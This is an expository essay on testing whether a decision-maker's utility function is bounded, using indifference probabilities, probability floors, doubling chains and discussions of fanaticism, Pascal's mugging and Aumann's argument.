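# Testing whether an agent's utility function is bounded, using lotteries over extreme outcomes

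## Lotteries, utility and what a bound means

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. The function is bounded if those numbers stay within some fixed range however good or bad the outcomes become, and unbounded otherwise. The difference matters mostly when the stakes are extreme. An agent whose utility has no ceiling will give up any sure good for a tiny chance of something sufficiently better, while an agent whose utility has a ceiling will refuse once the chance is small enough. An observer can't see an agent's utility function directly and has to infer it from the agent's choices between lotteries.

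A lottery here is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, and a sure outcome is a lottery in which one outcome has probability 1. For example, someone with wet washing may have to choose between two lotteries when the weather is uncertain. If she hangs the washing outside, the sun might dry it for free, or rain might soak it and she would have to start again. If she uses the tumble dryer, she is certain to get dry washing and a slightly larger electricity bill. She prefers one lottery to another if she would choose it over the other, and she is indifferent if she prefers neither. She hangs the washing out if the forecast gives a 95% chance of sunshine, but not if it gives 30%. At some chance in between, say 80%, she is indifferent.

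### The four axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found conditions under which a single utility function fits a whole set of such preferences. *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (Fishburn, 1970) gives a version with four axioms.

*Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.

*Transitivity* means that if she prefers P to Q and Q to R, she prefers P to R, and the same holds for indifference. The indifference condition is easy to doubt. Fishburn imagines a person who prefers $36 to $35 but is indifferent between either amount and an even chance of $100 or nothing. Real indifference often covers a range of values, which matters when a test asks for the exact probability at which someone becomes indifferent.

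*Independence* means that if the agent prefers Q to P, she also prefers a lottery that gives Q with some probability and R otherwise to one that gives P with the same probability and R otherwise, for any R. The usual defence splits the lottery into two stages. A coin flip determines whether she gets R or moves on to the choice between P and Q. She gets R on the same flips whether she would choose P or Q, so R should not affect which of the two she prefers.

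People do break this axiom. The economist Maurice Allais asked people to choose between $500,000 for sure and a lottery with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He then asked them to choose between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2,500,000. A fairly common response is to take the sure money in the first pair and the bigger prize in the second. Yet the decision in both pairs is whether to swap an 11% chance of $500,000 for a 10% chance of $2,500,000. The pairs differ only in the remaining 89%, which pays $500,000 in the first pair and nothing in the second, whichever option one chooses. Allais counted this against the axiom. The statistician Leonard Savage thought that many people would want to revise their answers once they saw the inconsistency.

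*Continuity*, also called the Archimedean axiom, is the condition that if X is better than B and B is better than A, then some mixture of X and A is better than B and some other mixture is worse. In Fishburn's illustration, an agent chooses between $1 and a gamble that pays $2 unless a coin lands heads on every one of n flips, in which case the agent is executed. An agent who takes the $1 however large n becomes violates continuity. With 100 flips, only one of more than 10^30 equally likely sequences is fatal. Defenders of the axiom point out that people accept a much higher risk of death when they cross the street for small gains.

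Continuity excludes infinite utility, which is different from unbounded utility. If an agent preferred any chance of heaven, however small, to a pleasant afternoon for sure, no real number could represent the utility of heaven for her. In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that preferences satisfying the other axioms but not continuity can be represented by a list of utilities in order of priority, where the agent compares two options by the first utility on which they differ. An unbounded utility function needs no such list, because it gives every outcome a finite utility, even though there is no limit on how large those utilities can be. A reply under *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, an online essay in favour of bounded utility, gives the example of the number of paper clips in the universe, which can be arbitrarily large but is finite in any particular universe.

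### What the theorem delivers

For lotteries with finitely many outcomes, an agent satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The theorem holds however she forms her preferences, even if she never calculates anything. Each lottery has finitely many outcomes, but they can be drawn from a set of any size.

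We can calculate the woman's utilities from her choices. We set the utility of soaked washing at 0 and of sun-dried washing at 1. She was indifferent between the dryer and an 80% chance of sun-dried washing, so the dryer must have the same utility as that lottery, which is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

Suppose A has utility 0 and B has utility 1. To find the utility of an outcome X that is better than B, we reverse the comparison and find the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting B for sure and a lottery that gives X with probability p and A otherwise. Then 1 = p × u(X), so u(X) = 1/p. If p is 2%, for example, X has utility 50. Her utility is therefore bounded above if p never falls below some positive number, however good X is, and unbounded above if p can get arbitrarily close to zero as X improves.

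The four axioms allow utility to be either bounded or unbounded. An agent whose utility for x units of some good is x satisfies all of them, and so does one whose utility is x/(1 + x), which is always less than 1. Fishburn does derive a bound, but only after allowing lotteries with infinitely many outcomes and adding an axiom to govern them. Whether an agent's utility is bounded therefore depends on her particular preferences, and can't be inferred just from their consistency over finite lotteries.

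### What the numbers mean

The utilities of 0 for soaked washing and 1 for sun-dried washing were arbitrary. If u represents an agent's preferences, so does any function v = a × u + b with a greater than zero, and no other function does. With a = 100 and b = 20, soaked washing has utility 20, the dryer 100 and sun-dried washing 120, and her choices stay the same.

The height of a bound therefore means nothing by itself. "Her utility never exceeds 120" and "her utility never exceeds 1" can describe the same person. But no choice of a and b can remove a ceiling, so the existence of a ceiling is a real feature of her preferences. Ratios of utility differences are real features too. The step from the dryer to sun-dried washing is a quarter of the step from soaked washing to the dryer on either scale (0.2 against 0.8, or 20 against 80). We can therefore say where a ceiling lies relative to other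 outcomes. For example, her choices can refute the claim that the ceiling is nine times as far above B as B is above A.

Whether a utility function is bounded is meaningful only if the function also represents preferences over lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* begins with a weaker requirement, that a utility function give the higher number to whichever of two outcomes the agent prefers. Under that requirement alone, any unbounded function could be replaced by a bounded one without changing any choice between sure things. For example, x and x/(1 + x) rank all sure amounts in the same order, but only the second is bounded. The two functions can still rank gambles differently. Suppose an agent can choose between 1 unit for sure and an even chance of 4 units or nothing. If her utility is x, the gamble has an expected utility of 2 and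 the sure unit has a utility of 1, so she gambles. If her utility is x/(1 + x), the gamble has an expected utility of half of 0.8, which is 0.4, and the sure unit has a utility of 0.5, so she declines.

### Bounded above, bounded below

Utility is *bounded above* if there is a number that no outcome's utility exceeds, and *bounded below* if there is a number that no outcome's utility falls beneath. "Bounded" without qualification means both. A utility function can have one bound without the other. For example, the function 1 − 2^(−x), where x is positive for gains and negative for losses, is bounded above but not below. A gain of 10 has utility 0.999 and no gain reaches 1, but a loss of 10 has utility −1,023, and utility keeps falling without limit as losses grow. An agent with this utility function would be hard to tempt with large prizes but easy to deter with large penalties. Evidence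 about whether an agent's utility is bounded above is therefore not evidence about whether it is bounded below, or vice versa.

In the washing example, utility must be bounded, because there are only three outcomes and any finite list of numbers has a largest and a smallest member. Utility is also bounded over an infinite set of outcomes if one of them is best and another worst, because the utilities of those two are the bounds. Whether utility has an upper bound is an open question only if outcomes can keep improving without end, and whether it has a lower bound is open only if they can keep getting worse. This is why the literature so often uses examples with enormous fortunes, very long lives and very large populations.

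### Diminishing returns are not a bound

The most common mistake about bounds is to infer one from diminishing returns. Fishburn gives the example of a small construction firm's owner who is preparing a bid. The owner is indifferent between a sure profit of $10,000 and an even chance of gaining $100,000 or losing $10,000. He is also indifferent between a sure profit of $50,000 and a gamble with an 80% chance of gaining $100,000 and a 20% chance of losing $10,000. If the loss has utility 0 and the $100,000 gain has utility 1, then the sure profits of $10,000 and $50,000 have utilities 0.5 and 0.8.

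So the first $20,000 of improvement, from the loss up to a $10,000 profit, is worth 0.5 to him. The next $40,000 is worth only 0.3, and the last $50,000 only 0.2. He is also risk-averse, meaning he values a gamble below its average payout. The even-chance gamble pays $45,000 on average, but he would swap it for a certain $10,000. These values don't show whether his utility would level off if the profits ran into the billions.

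Three functions show what can happen further out. In each of them x is the amount of some good, starting from nothing, and each further unit adds less utility than the one before, so all three describe risk-averse agents. (The logarithm is the natural one.)

| | log(1 + x) | √x | x/(1 + x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of 1 unit | 0.69 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Utility of 100 units | 4.62 | 10 | 0.990 |
| Utility of 10,000 units | 9.21 | 100 | 0.9999 |
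| Utility of 1,000,000 units | 13.82 | 1,000 | 0.999999 |
| Sure amount exactly as good as an even chance of 1,000,000 units, otherwise nothing | 999 | 250,000 | 0.999998 |

A utility function can be unbounded even if the utility added by each extra unit shrinks towards zero. The square root of x exceeds any number M once x is greater than M squared. The logarithm ln(1 + x) grows much more slowly, but every doubling of 1 + x adds about 0.69, so it also eventually exceeds any limit. Reaching a utility of 100 takes about 2.7 × 10^43 units, which is an absurd quantity of almost anything but still finite.

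With x/(1 + x) they do not. An agent who already has N units has only 1/(1 + N) of utility left to gain from all further units combined. As the bottom row of the table shows, even if the prize rises from a million units to a trillion, an even chance of it is still worth slightly less to her than a single unit for sure. For the other two agents, the sure equivalent grows without limit as the prize grows.

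She has no best outcome, however, because her utility, x/(1 + x), rises with every unit and approaches 1 without reaching it. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* treats "bounded" as meaning that utility has a maximum and a minimum value, but this function is bounded and has no maximum. So the fact that an agent always wants more is not evidence that its utility is unbounded.

The essay also offers an introspective test. Its author imagines improving a utopia step by step, notices that the improvements bring less and less, and takes this as a sign of bounded utility, reasoning that with unbounded utility the gains would stay about the same size. However, logarithmic utility is unbounded, and someone who had it would notice the same tapering off when adding one good thing at a time.

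### Money and everything else

The construction firm's owner was choosing between sums of money, as people in experiments usually do. But outcomes can differ in more than money, so a bound on the utility of money need not be a bound on utility overall.

Suppose an agent's utility is m/(1 + m) + y, where m is her wealth and y is the number of good years she lives. If y is fixed, no amount of money can raise her utility by as much as 1, so she will turn down long shots at vast fortunes just as a bounded agent would. But her utility is unbounded if y can grow without limit, and she would take a long shot at a sufficiently long life.

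If an agent's utility is bounded over all outcomes, it is bounded over money, because sums of money are among the outcomes. An agent with unbounded utility for money therefore has an unbounded utility function. But a bound on utility for money doesn't establish whether utility is bounded over all outcomes.

*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* discusses a comment that makes the same point about population as about money. Suppose each extra happy person adds less to Alice's utility than the last, and the total they can add is limited. A stranger will then not persuade her by promising to create a colossal number of happy copies of her. The stranger may still persuade her by promising one colossally well-off copy, unless the amount a single life can add is also limited.

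Utility over money differs more from utility over all outcomes for losses than for gains. A person can lose only what they own and can borrow, so monetary losses stop at ruin, and this limit alone puts a floor on their utility. People can suffer worse things than ruin, and how bad ruin is gives little evidence of whether pain or illness could get worse without limit.

Even if an agent's utility for money really is bounded, the bound may mostly reflect what is for sale. Past a certain point, there is little left to buy that she wants. Suppose the agent with utility m/(1 + m) + y could always buy more good years at a fixed price. She would then have a use for every additional dollar, and her utility for money would no longer be bounded, even though what she cares about had not changed.

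## The standard test: a sure good against a tiny chance of something far better

To test whether an agent's utility is bounded above, we start with two outcomes, a baseline A and a sure prize B that she prefers to A. We then pick an extreme prize X that she prefers to B, and let her choose between B for sure and a lottery that gives X with probability p and A otherwise. We adjust p until she is indifferent, and call that value her indifference probability for X, written p*(X). Then we repeat this with better and better prizes to see whether p*(X) can get arbitrarily close to zero.

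For example, let A be no holiday, B a week's holiday and X a year's holiday. If she prefers a 50% chance of the year to a certain week, we offer her a 25% chance, and if she refuses that, we offer 37.5%. Ten such questions are enough to find p*(X) to within a tenth of a percentage point.

An agent who satisfies the four axioms has exactly one indifference probability for each X. By independence, she prefers a higher chance of X to a lower one, so as p rises she switches from B to the lottery at most once. By continuity, she refuses the lottery at some p and accepts it at another, so she does switch. Lehmann's *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* gives a medical example. A patient can do nothing and die within weeks, or have an operation that leads either to a long and happy life or to death on the operating table. If his preferences satisfy the axioms, he is indifferent between the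 two options at exactly one success rate.

The agent's answers don't have to be exact, because the test depends on how they change over many prizes. Suppose A has utility 0 and B has utility 1, and the agent can't decide between B and the gamble when the chance of X is anywhere from 1% to 2%. Then the utility of X is somewhere between 50 and 100, which is precise enough for this test.

We have to describe X as an outcome, such as a number of years or a sum of money, and never as an amount of utility. Suppose A has utility 0 and B has utility 900, and someone offers the agent a one-in-a-thousand chance of a prize "worth a million units of utility". If such a prize exists, she prefers the lottery by definition, since its expected utility is 1,000. If her utility never exceeds 500,000, no such prize exists. We also have to improve X in whatever ways matter to her, not just by adding money.

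### The probability floor

At the indifference probability, B and the lottery have the same expected utility:

u(B) = p*(X) × u(X) + (1 − p*(X)) × u(A)

Solving for p*(X) gives

p*(X) = (u(B) − u(A)) / (u(X) − u(A))

The numerator of this fraction stays fixed throughout the test, while the denominator grows as X improves. p*(X) therefore falls for every agent, so the fall alone doesn't show whether utility is bounded. That depends on whether p*(X) can get arbitrarily close to zero. The *probability floor* is the greatest lower bound of p*(X) over all outcomes X better than B, and utility is bounded above exactly when this floor is above zero.

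To prove this, first suppose that utility is bounded above, and let S be the smallest number that no outcome's utility exceeds (the supremum of u, or sup u). Then u(X) − u(A) is at most S − u(A), so p*(X) is at least (u(B) − u(A)) / (S − u(A)). This lower bound is positive and doesn't depend on X.

Suppose instead that p*(X) never falls below some positive number f. Rearranging the formula gives u(X) = u(A) + (u(B) − u(A)) / p*(X). Since p*(X) is at least f, u(X) is at most u(A) + (u(B) − u(A)) / f for every outcome X better than B. All other outcomes are no better than B, so their utilities don't exceed this number either. Utility is therefore bounded above.

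We can also say exactly where the floor is. Since S is the smallest upper bound, there are outcomes with utilities as close to S as we like, and their indifference probabilities come as close as we like to the limit found in the first half of the proof. So

probability floor = (u(B) − u(A)) / (sup u − u(A))

If A has utility 0 and B has utility 1, the floor is 1 divided by the ceiling. A floor of 2%, for example, means the ceiling is 50 times as far above A as B is. An agent with this floor will refuse a 1% chance of any prize but accept a 3% chance of a sufficiently good one. At exactly 2%, she refuses every prize unless there is a best possible outcome, in which case she is indifferent between B and a 2% chance of that outcome.

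### Three agents take the test

The table applies the formula to the square root of x, log(1 + x) and x/(1 + x), where x is again the amount of some good. The baseline A is 0 units and the sure prize B is 1 unit.

| Extreme prize X | √x | log(1 + x) | x/(1 + x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 31.6% | 28.9% | 55% |
| 1,000 units | 3.2% | 10.0% | 50.05% |
| 1,000,000 units | 0.1% | 5.0% | 50.00005% |
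| 10^12 units | 0.0001% | 2.5% | 50.00000000005% |
| Probability floor | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The agent with utility x/(1 + x) barely changes her answer after the first few prizes. Whether the prize is a thousand units or a trillion, she wants slightly more than an even chance of winning it before she will risk her single unit. For the square-root agent, a prize a hundred times as large makes the indifference probability ten times smaller, so for a trillion units she accepts any chance better than one in a million.

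The logarithmic agent is harder to diagnose. Her utility is unbounded, but even for a trillion units she wants a chance of at least 2.5%. Her indifference probability is 1/n when 1 + X equals 2^n, so it falls to 10% at 1,023 units and 1% at about 1.3 × 10^30 units. It doesn't fall to one in a thousand until the prize is about 2^1000 units, or 10^301. Wilkinson points out in *In defence of fanaticism* that even 10^100 is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In any feasible test with real prizes, then, this agent would turn down a one-in-a-thousand chance of everything on offer, just as a bounded agent might.

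A tester can also make the opposite mistake and take a bounded utility function for an unbounded one. Suppose an agent's utility is x up to 10^15 units and stays at 10^15 for anything more. Her utility is bounded, with a probability floor of one in 10^15. But she will give up her sure unit for any chance better than one in a trillion of getting a trillion units, while the square-root agent, whose utility is unbounded, needs a chance better than one in a million. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) makes this point about Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for a small amount of money and promises to use magic to provide a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. An agent with unbounded utility would pay if the promise were large enough, but so would an agent whose utility had a high enough ceiling. *Lotteries and Menus* (Shapley 1976) likewise distinguishes unbounded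 utilities from ones that are "unbelievably large, but mathematically bounded".

Whether the agent's utility has a ceiling therefore depends on all possible prizes, and no finite set of answers can settle this without further assumptions.

### Choosing the baseline and the sure prize

If the agent maximises expected utility, the choice of A and B affects the size of the probability floor but not whether it is above zero. The numerator in the formula for the floor is positive for any A and any B better than A, so the floor is zero only if sup u is infinite. One pair of outcomes is therefore enough to determine whether u is bounded above, provided that some outcomes are better than B.

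The agent with utility x/(1 + x) shows how much the size can vary. Her utilities for 0, 1 and 9 units are 0, 0.5 and 0.9, and her ceiling is 1. Her floors are:

- 50% if A is nothing and B is 1 unit
- 80% if A is 1 unit and B is 9 units
- 90% if A is nothing and B is 9 units

If the bounded agent is offered a sure 9 units, she is already close to her utility ceiling and won't risk them even for an 89% chance of a trillion. If B is a thousandth of a unit and A is nothing, the floor on her indifference probability is just under 0.1%. Choosing such a small B doesn't solve the problem of the absurd prizes needed to test the logarithmic agent. It brings the logarithmic agent's indifference probability down to one in a thousand with a prize of less than 2 units, but the bounded agent's also falls below one in a thousand once the prize is over 1,000 units. A tester can infer little from a low indifference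 probability without also knowing how much better B is than A.

The three floors are not independent of each other. One minus the floor is the fraction of the distance from A up to the ceiling that remains once the agent has B:

1 − floor = (sup u − u(B)) / (sup u − u(A))

Going from nothing to 1 unit leaves 50% of the distance, and going from 1 unit to 9 leaves 20% of what remained. Going from nothing to 9 units therefore leaves 20% of 50%, or 10%, so the floor for that pair must be 90%. If an agent's floors for the three pairs were 50%, 80% and 70%, no single utility function could produce them, so either she doesn't maximise expected utility or we have measured something wrongly.

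We can run this check without finding the floors, because the same rule applies to the indifference probabilities for any one prize. With X set at 99 units, this agent's indifference probabilities for the three pairs are 50.5%, 81.6% and 90.9%. Subtracting each from 100% gives 49.5%, 18.4% and 9.1%, and the first two multiply to give the third, as the rule requires. A tester can therefore use moderate prizes to check whether an agent's answers fit one utility function before interpreting her refusals of extreme ones.

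### The test for a lower bound

To find out whether utility is bounded below, we make the bad outcome extreme instead of the good one. The agent can have A for sure, or she can have a lottery that gives B with probability 1 − q and some terrible outcome Z, worse than A, with probability q. She is indifferent when

q*(Z) = (u(B) − u(A)) / (u(B) − u(Z))

As Z gets worse, the denominator grows and q*(Z) falls. By the same reasoning as before, utility is bounded below exactly when q*(Z) never falls below some positive number. The greatest such number is (u(B) − u(A)) / (u(B) − inf u), where inf u is the largest number that no outcome's utility falls below.

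Fishburn's choice between $1 for sure and $2 with a chance of execution has this form, but he used it to illustrate continuity. Testing continuity only requires checking whether the agent accepts the gamble at some positive q, with Z fixed. To test for a lower bound, we must find q* for a series of terrible outcomes and see whether q* approaches zero.

The function 1 − 2^(−x), which is bounded above but not below, gives opposite results on the two tests. Let A be no change and B a gain of 1 unit, with utilities 0 and 0.5. Since the upper bound is 1, the agent's probability floor for gains is 50%, and she will refuse a 50% chance of any gain, however large, if she can have B for sure. But she will give up A for a gamble between B and a loss of 10 units only if the probability of the loss is at most one in 2,047. For a loss of 20 units, the maximum is about one in 2.1 million, and it approaches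 zero as the loss grows.

A lower bound on utility makes an agent accept risks that other people might find appalling, whereas a ceiling makes her refuse some gambles no matter how large the prize. Suppose her utility is x/(1 + |x|), where |x| is the size of the gain or loss, so that it lies between −1 and 1. With the same A and B, q*(Z) is always above one third. She will therefore accept a one-in-three chance of any loss, however large, for the sake of 1 unit.

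*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes the corresponding choice over years of suffering. Someone whose utility function has no lower bound prefers many years of certain suffering to a gamble with an arbitrarily small chance of sufficiently longer suffering and otherwise none. In our notation, A is the certain suffering, B is no suffering and Z is the much longer suffering. Beckstead and Thomas find this preference about as counterintuitive as taking long shots at enormous gains, but they are especially sceptical that value has a lower bound, because each additional year of bad life doesn't seem less bad than the ones before it.

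### Fanaticism

Some agents will take the lottery at any positive probability, so long as X is good enough. Philosophers call this fanaticism. In Wilkinson's definition, for any probability above zero and any finite value v, there is a finite value V large enough that getting V with that probability, and 0 otherwise, is better than getting v for sure. Beckstead and Thomas call almost the same condition recklessness. One of their examples is a choice between 100 more years of happy life for sure and a one-in-a-trillion chance of a far longer but finite life, with immediate death otherwise. A reckless agent takes the chance if the longer life is long enough.

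Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* illustrates the idea with two utopias. However good Utopia is, the fanatic would give up the certainty of it for a tiny chance of Mega Utopia, if Mega Utopia is sufficiently better. In another of Kosonen's examples, one charity saves one person for certain, and another has a 10^-26 chance of saving 10^27 people. A donor whose utility is the number of people saved has an indifference probability of 10^-27 for saving 10^27 people. The second charity offers ten times that probability, so she donates to it, even though this almost certainly means that someone dies whom the first charity would have saved.

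These definitions cover every sure prize, whereas our test uses just one B, but this makes no difference for an agent who maximises expected utility. If she accepts at every positive p for a single pair A and B, her utility is unbounded above, so she will also accept at every positive p for any other pair. Beckstead and Thomas's proof starts with any sure payoff and any positive probability p. If value is unbounded above, some other payoff is more than 1/p times as valuable as the sure one, so a chance p of getting it has a higher expected value.

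Wilkinson also stresses that the 0 in his definition need not be an empty world or a life of no value. The choice of zero is arbitrary, so an outcome with many happy lives or one with enormous suffering can have value 0 on some scale. Fanaticism therefore applies just as much when the baseline is already very good, as long as the differences in value are in the right proportions.

However, an agent can think that value is unbounded without being a fanatic. Wilkinson distinguishes expected value theory, which ranks lotteries by the average value of their outcomes, from expected utility theory, which allows the utility of an outcome to be any increasing function of its value. Suppose someone thinks that saving a million lives is exactly a million times as good as saving one, and so on without limit. She might still rank lotteries by the expected value of a bounded function of the number of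 lives saved. She would then prefer a sure good to a small enough chance of saving any number of lives. Our test measures the utility function that governs her choices. It shows how much better she judges one outcome to be than another only if she bases that judgment on the risks she would take.

### Aumann's argument

Aumann (1977) used this kind of choice in *The St. Petersburg paradox* to argue that utility should be bounded. The debate was about a lottery with an infinite expected payout, but as Lehmann summarises the argument, it needs only a lottery with two outcomes. The sure prize B is a long and happy life and the baseline A is death. If utility were unbounded, then for every probability above zero, however small, there would be something so good that the agent would give up the long and happy life for that chance of getting it, and would die if the gamble failed. Aumann found this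 very unreasonable and concluded that utility is bounded.

*The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox* lists Menger, Vickrey and Samuelson alongside Aumann among writers who require utility to have finite bounds, and Wilkinson adds Kenneth Arrow. According to *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), many decision theorists have concluded that unbounded utilities are irrational because they allow lotteries with infinite expected utility. Aumann's argument does not depend on such lotteries, so refusing to consider them does not answer it.

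The argument is valid for an agent who maximises expected utility. It requires only one positive probability at which she would refuse the gamble however good the prize. If she would refuse at one in a million, for example, her utility ceiling is at most a million times as far above death as the long and happy life is.

As the probability gets smaller, the premise becomes easier to accept, but the conclusion becomes proportionally weaker. Someone who is sure only that she would refuse at one in 10^100 can conclude that her ceiling is at most 10^100 times as far above death as the long and happy life is. A ceiling that high might never affect a decision she faces.

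The harder problem is that the premise covers every possible good, and nobody can consider them all. Suppose an agent's utility is log(1 + x), where x is the number of happy years she has left, and she can have 80 of them for sure. She will give them up for a one-in-a-million chance of a longer life only if that life lasts at least 81^1,000,000 years, a number with about 1.9 million digits. Her utility is unbounded, but she will find the gamble as absurd as Aumann did, even when the prize is the best life she can imagine.

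Larger numbers don't improve the test much. Alignment Forum's *Lifespan Dilemma* describes a later thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an agent chooses between probably living for roughly 10^(10^10) years and accepting near-certain death with a 1 in 10^1000 chance of living far longer. The first option seems better no matter how long the second life would last. But if we treat the first option as certain, the agent with logarithmic utility also prefers it until the longer life reaches about 10^(10^1010) years. Few people who reject the gamble can have considered lifespans that long.

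An agent may also refuse the gamble for reasons other than a ceiling on utility, such as a tendency to treat very small probabilities as zero. Even if Aumann's reaction does reflect a ceiling, it is mainly evidence about the preferences of people who share it. Wilkinson accepts that fanaticism is counterintuitive but defends it on the grounds that rejecting it leads to worse consequences.

Lehmann finds Aumann's argument against unbounded utility very convincing, but argues that it doesn't rule out infinite utility. Perhaps a long and happy life is infinitely better than death. That would explain why a patient with only weeks to live might prefer the operation however small its chance of success. This patient has no indifference probability and so violates continuity, but Lehmann doesn't think we can dismiss the patient as irrational. And if nothing is better than a long and happy life, the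 patient would have no reason to gamble it away.

But infinite utility alone would not keep him from gambling. If other outcomes could be any number of times as good as the long and happy life, then however small the chance of success, some prize would be worth risking that life for, even though the life was infinitely better than death. Lehmann's reply works only if no outcome is more than some fixed number of times better than the long and happy life, which is a kind of ceiling. It also fits badly with how people treat small risks, since someone for whom survival was infinitely better than both death and any sum of money would never accept payment for a slightly higher risk of dying.

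## Tests that use ordinary probabilities

The standard test calculates the utility of X from the agent's indifference probability, so any error in that probability causes an error in the utility. If the agent treats chances of one in a million and one in ten thousand alike, the calculated utility can be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities are Distorted or Unknown*, name misconceptions about probability as an important cause of violations of expected utility. Larger probabilities can lead to errors too. In one of their experiments, people wanted a 54% chance of a prize, on average, when their answers to other questions implied 25%.

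A tester can avoid much of this by building a large utility difference out of many smaller ones, using questions that each involve at most a coin flip. The prizes still have to become enormous.

### The doubling chain

We start again with a baseline A of utility 0 and a sure prize B of utility 1, and call B the first outcome in a chain, X(0). We then look for a better outcome X(1) such that an even chance of X(1), otherwise A, is exactly as good as X(0) for sure. Since 1 = ½ × u(X(1)), the utility of X(1) is 2. Next we treat X(1) as the sure prize and look for an X(2) that makes her indifferent in the same way, and so on. Each link doubles the utility distance from the baseline:

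u(X(n)) − u(A) = 2^n × (u(B) − u(A))

Ten links give a distance of 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. For an agent who satisfies the axioms, the chain gives the same information as the standard test. She is indifferent between X(1) and an even chance of X(2), so by independence we can replace X(1) with that chance in the first lottery. B is then as good as a 25% chance of X(2). Repeating the substitution shows that B is as good as a one in 1,048,576 chance of X(20), although she was never asked about such a small chance.

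Now suppose that the agent reaches X(n) and refuses to swap it for an even chance of any outcome, however good. Then half of u(X) − u(A) is less than u(X(n)) − u(A) for every X, so no outcome is more than twice as far above A as X(n) is, and her utility is bounded above. Conversely, a bounded agent's chain has to stop, because repeated doubling exceeds any ceiling. For instance, if the ceiling is 1,000 times as far above A as B is, the chain has at most nine links.

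An exact match may not exist if the outcomes come in whole units, such as lives saved. We can then use any outcome for which she accepts the coin flip. That outcome is at least twice as far from the baseline as the last one, which is enough for the argument.

The table shows the chains for the three agents from the previous section. The baseline is receiving nothing, and the first sure prize is a tenth of a unit.

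| Outcome | √x | log(1 + x) | x/(1 + x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X(0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| X(1) | 0.4 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| X(2) | 1.6 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| X(3) | 6.4 | 1.14 | 2.67 |
| X(4) | 25.6 | 3.59 | none |
| X(5) | 102.4 | 20.1 | none |
| X(10) | 104,858 | 2.4 × 10^42 | none |

The bounded agent's chain stops at 2.67 units, which has a utility of 0.73. To risk it on a coin flip, she would need a prize with a utility of 1.45, and no such prize exists. The tester can conclude that her ceiling, which is actually 1, is between 0.73 and 1.45. The logarithmic agent's chain never stops, but its tenth link requires 10^42 units, so she is still hard to distinguish from a bounded agent.

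The same procedure works for losses. We start with a bad outcome Z(0) and look for a Z(1) such that an even chance of Z(1) or A is as bad as Z(0) for certain. Suppose the agent's utility is 1 − 2^(−x). If Z(0) is a loss of 1 unit, then Z(1) is a loss of 1.58 units, Z(2) a loss of 2.32 and Z(10) a loss of about 10, and the chain never ends. If she starts from a gain of 1 unit instead, the chain stops at once, because that gain has a utility of 1/2 and the next would need a utility of 1, which no gain reaches.

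### Why distorted probabilities don't break the chain

Suppose the agent gives a probability p the weight w(p) when she chooses. If A has utility 0, an even chance of X, otherwise A, is worth w(½) × u(X) to her, and each link multiplies the distance from the baseline by 1/w(½). If w(½) is 0.4, each link multiplies it by 2.5, and ten links give a distance of 9,537 instead of the 1,024 the tester would have calculated.

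The calculated utilities are wrong, but the conclusion about whether utility is bounded still holds. Any number above 1, multiplied by itself enough times, exceeds any bound, so an endless chain still means that utility is unbounded. If she refuses every possible prize at X(n), no outcome is more than 2.5 times as far above the baseline in utility as X(n).

The argument works only if w(½) is strictly between 0 and 1. An agent with w(½) = 0 ignores the chance of winning, so she refuses every coin flip whether or not her utility is bounded. An agent with w(½) = 1 treats the flip as a sure win, so the prizes in the chain never grow. The argument also assumes that w(½) stays the same as the prizes grow.

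The standard test does not distinguish bounded utility from a disregard for small probabilities. Consider an agent with unbounded utility who treats any chance below one in a million as zero. She will turn down a one-in-two-million chance of any prize, so the standard test finds a probability floor and wrongly indicates that her utility is bounded. In the doubling chain she never meets a probability below one half, so her chain continues without end. If an agent has a floor on the standard test but an endless doubling chain, she refuses the gambles in the standard test because of how she treats small chances.

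### Small steps: the deathbed story

Any fixed factor above 1 will do, so the steps can be much smaller than a doubling. Beckstead and Thomas tell a story in which God gives a dying person a ticket good for one more year of happy life. The devil then offers a series of swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability of getting them by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the person holds a ticket with a less than one in 10^21 chance of giving 10^50,000 years, and dies that night.

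Let Y(n) be the prize on the ticket after n swaps, and let dying that night have utility 0 and one more year utility 1. An agent who maximises expected utility accepts the nth swap only if

0.999^n × u(Y(n)) ≥ 0.999^(n−1) × u(Y(n−1))

Dividing both sides by 0.999^n gives u(Y(n)) ≥ u(Y(n−1)) / 0.999. After n acceptances, the utility of Y(n) is therefore at least (1/0.999)^n. A single swap raises this lower bound by only about 0.1%, but 693 swaps double it, as one link of the doubling chain does, and 10,000 imply a utility of at least 22,000. Accepting all 50,000 implies that the difference in utility between some outcome and dying that night is more than 5 × 10^21 times the difference between living one more year and dying that night.

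A bounded agent must therefore refuse a swap at some point. If the utility gap between dying that night and her ceiling is a million times the gap between dying that night and living one more year, she refuses by the 13,809th swap at the latest, and may well refuse much sooner. For example, an agent with utility x/(1 + x) for x years accepts three swaps and then keeps her ticket for 1,000 years. Those years have a utility of 0.999001, while a 99.9% chance of a prize at the ceiling of 1 would be worth 0.999, so she won't give up another 0.1% of her probability for any number of years.

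However, a refusal in the story as told does not show that an agent's utility is bounded. The agent with utility log(1 + x) accepts the first 999 swaps and refuses the thousandth, which would take her from 10^999 years to 10^1000. Her utility is unbounded, and she would accept if the devil offered slightly more than ten times as many years. To establish a bound, the tester has to let the agent make the prize as large as she likes at each step.

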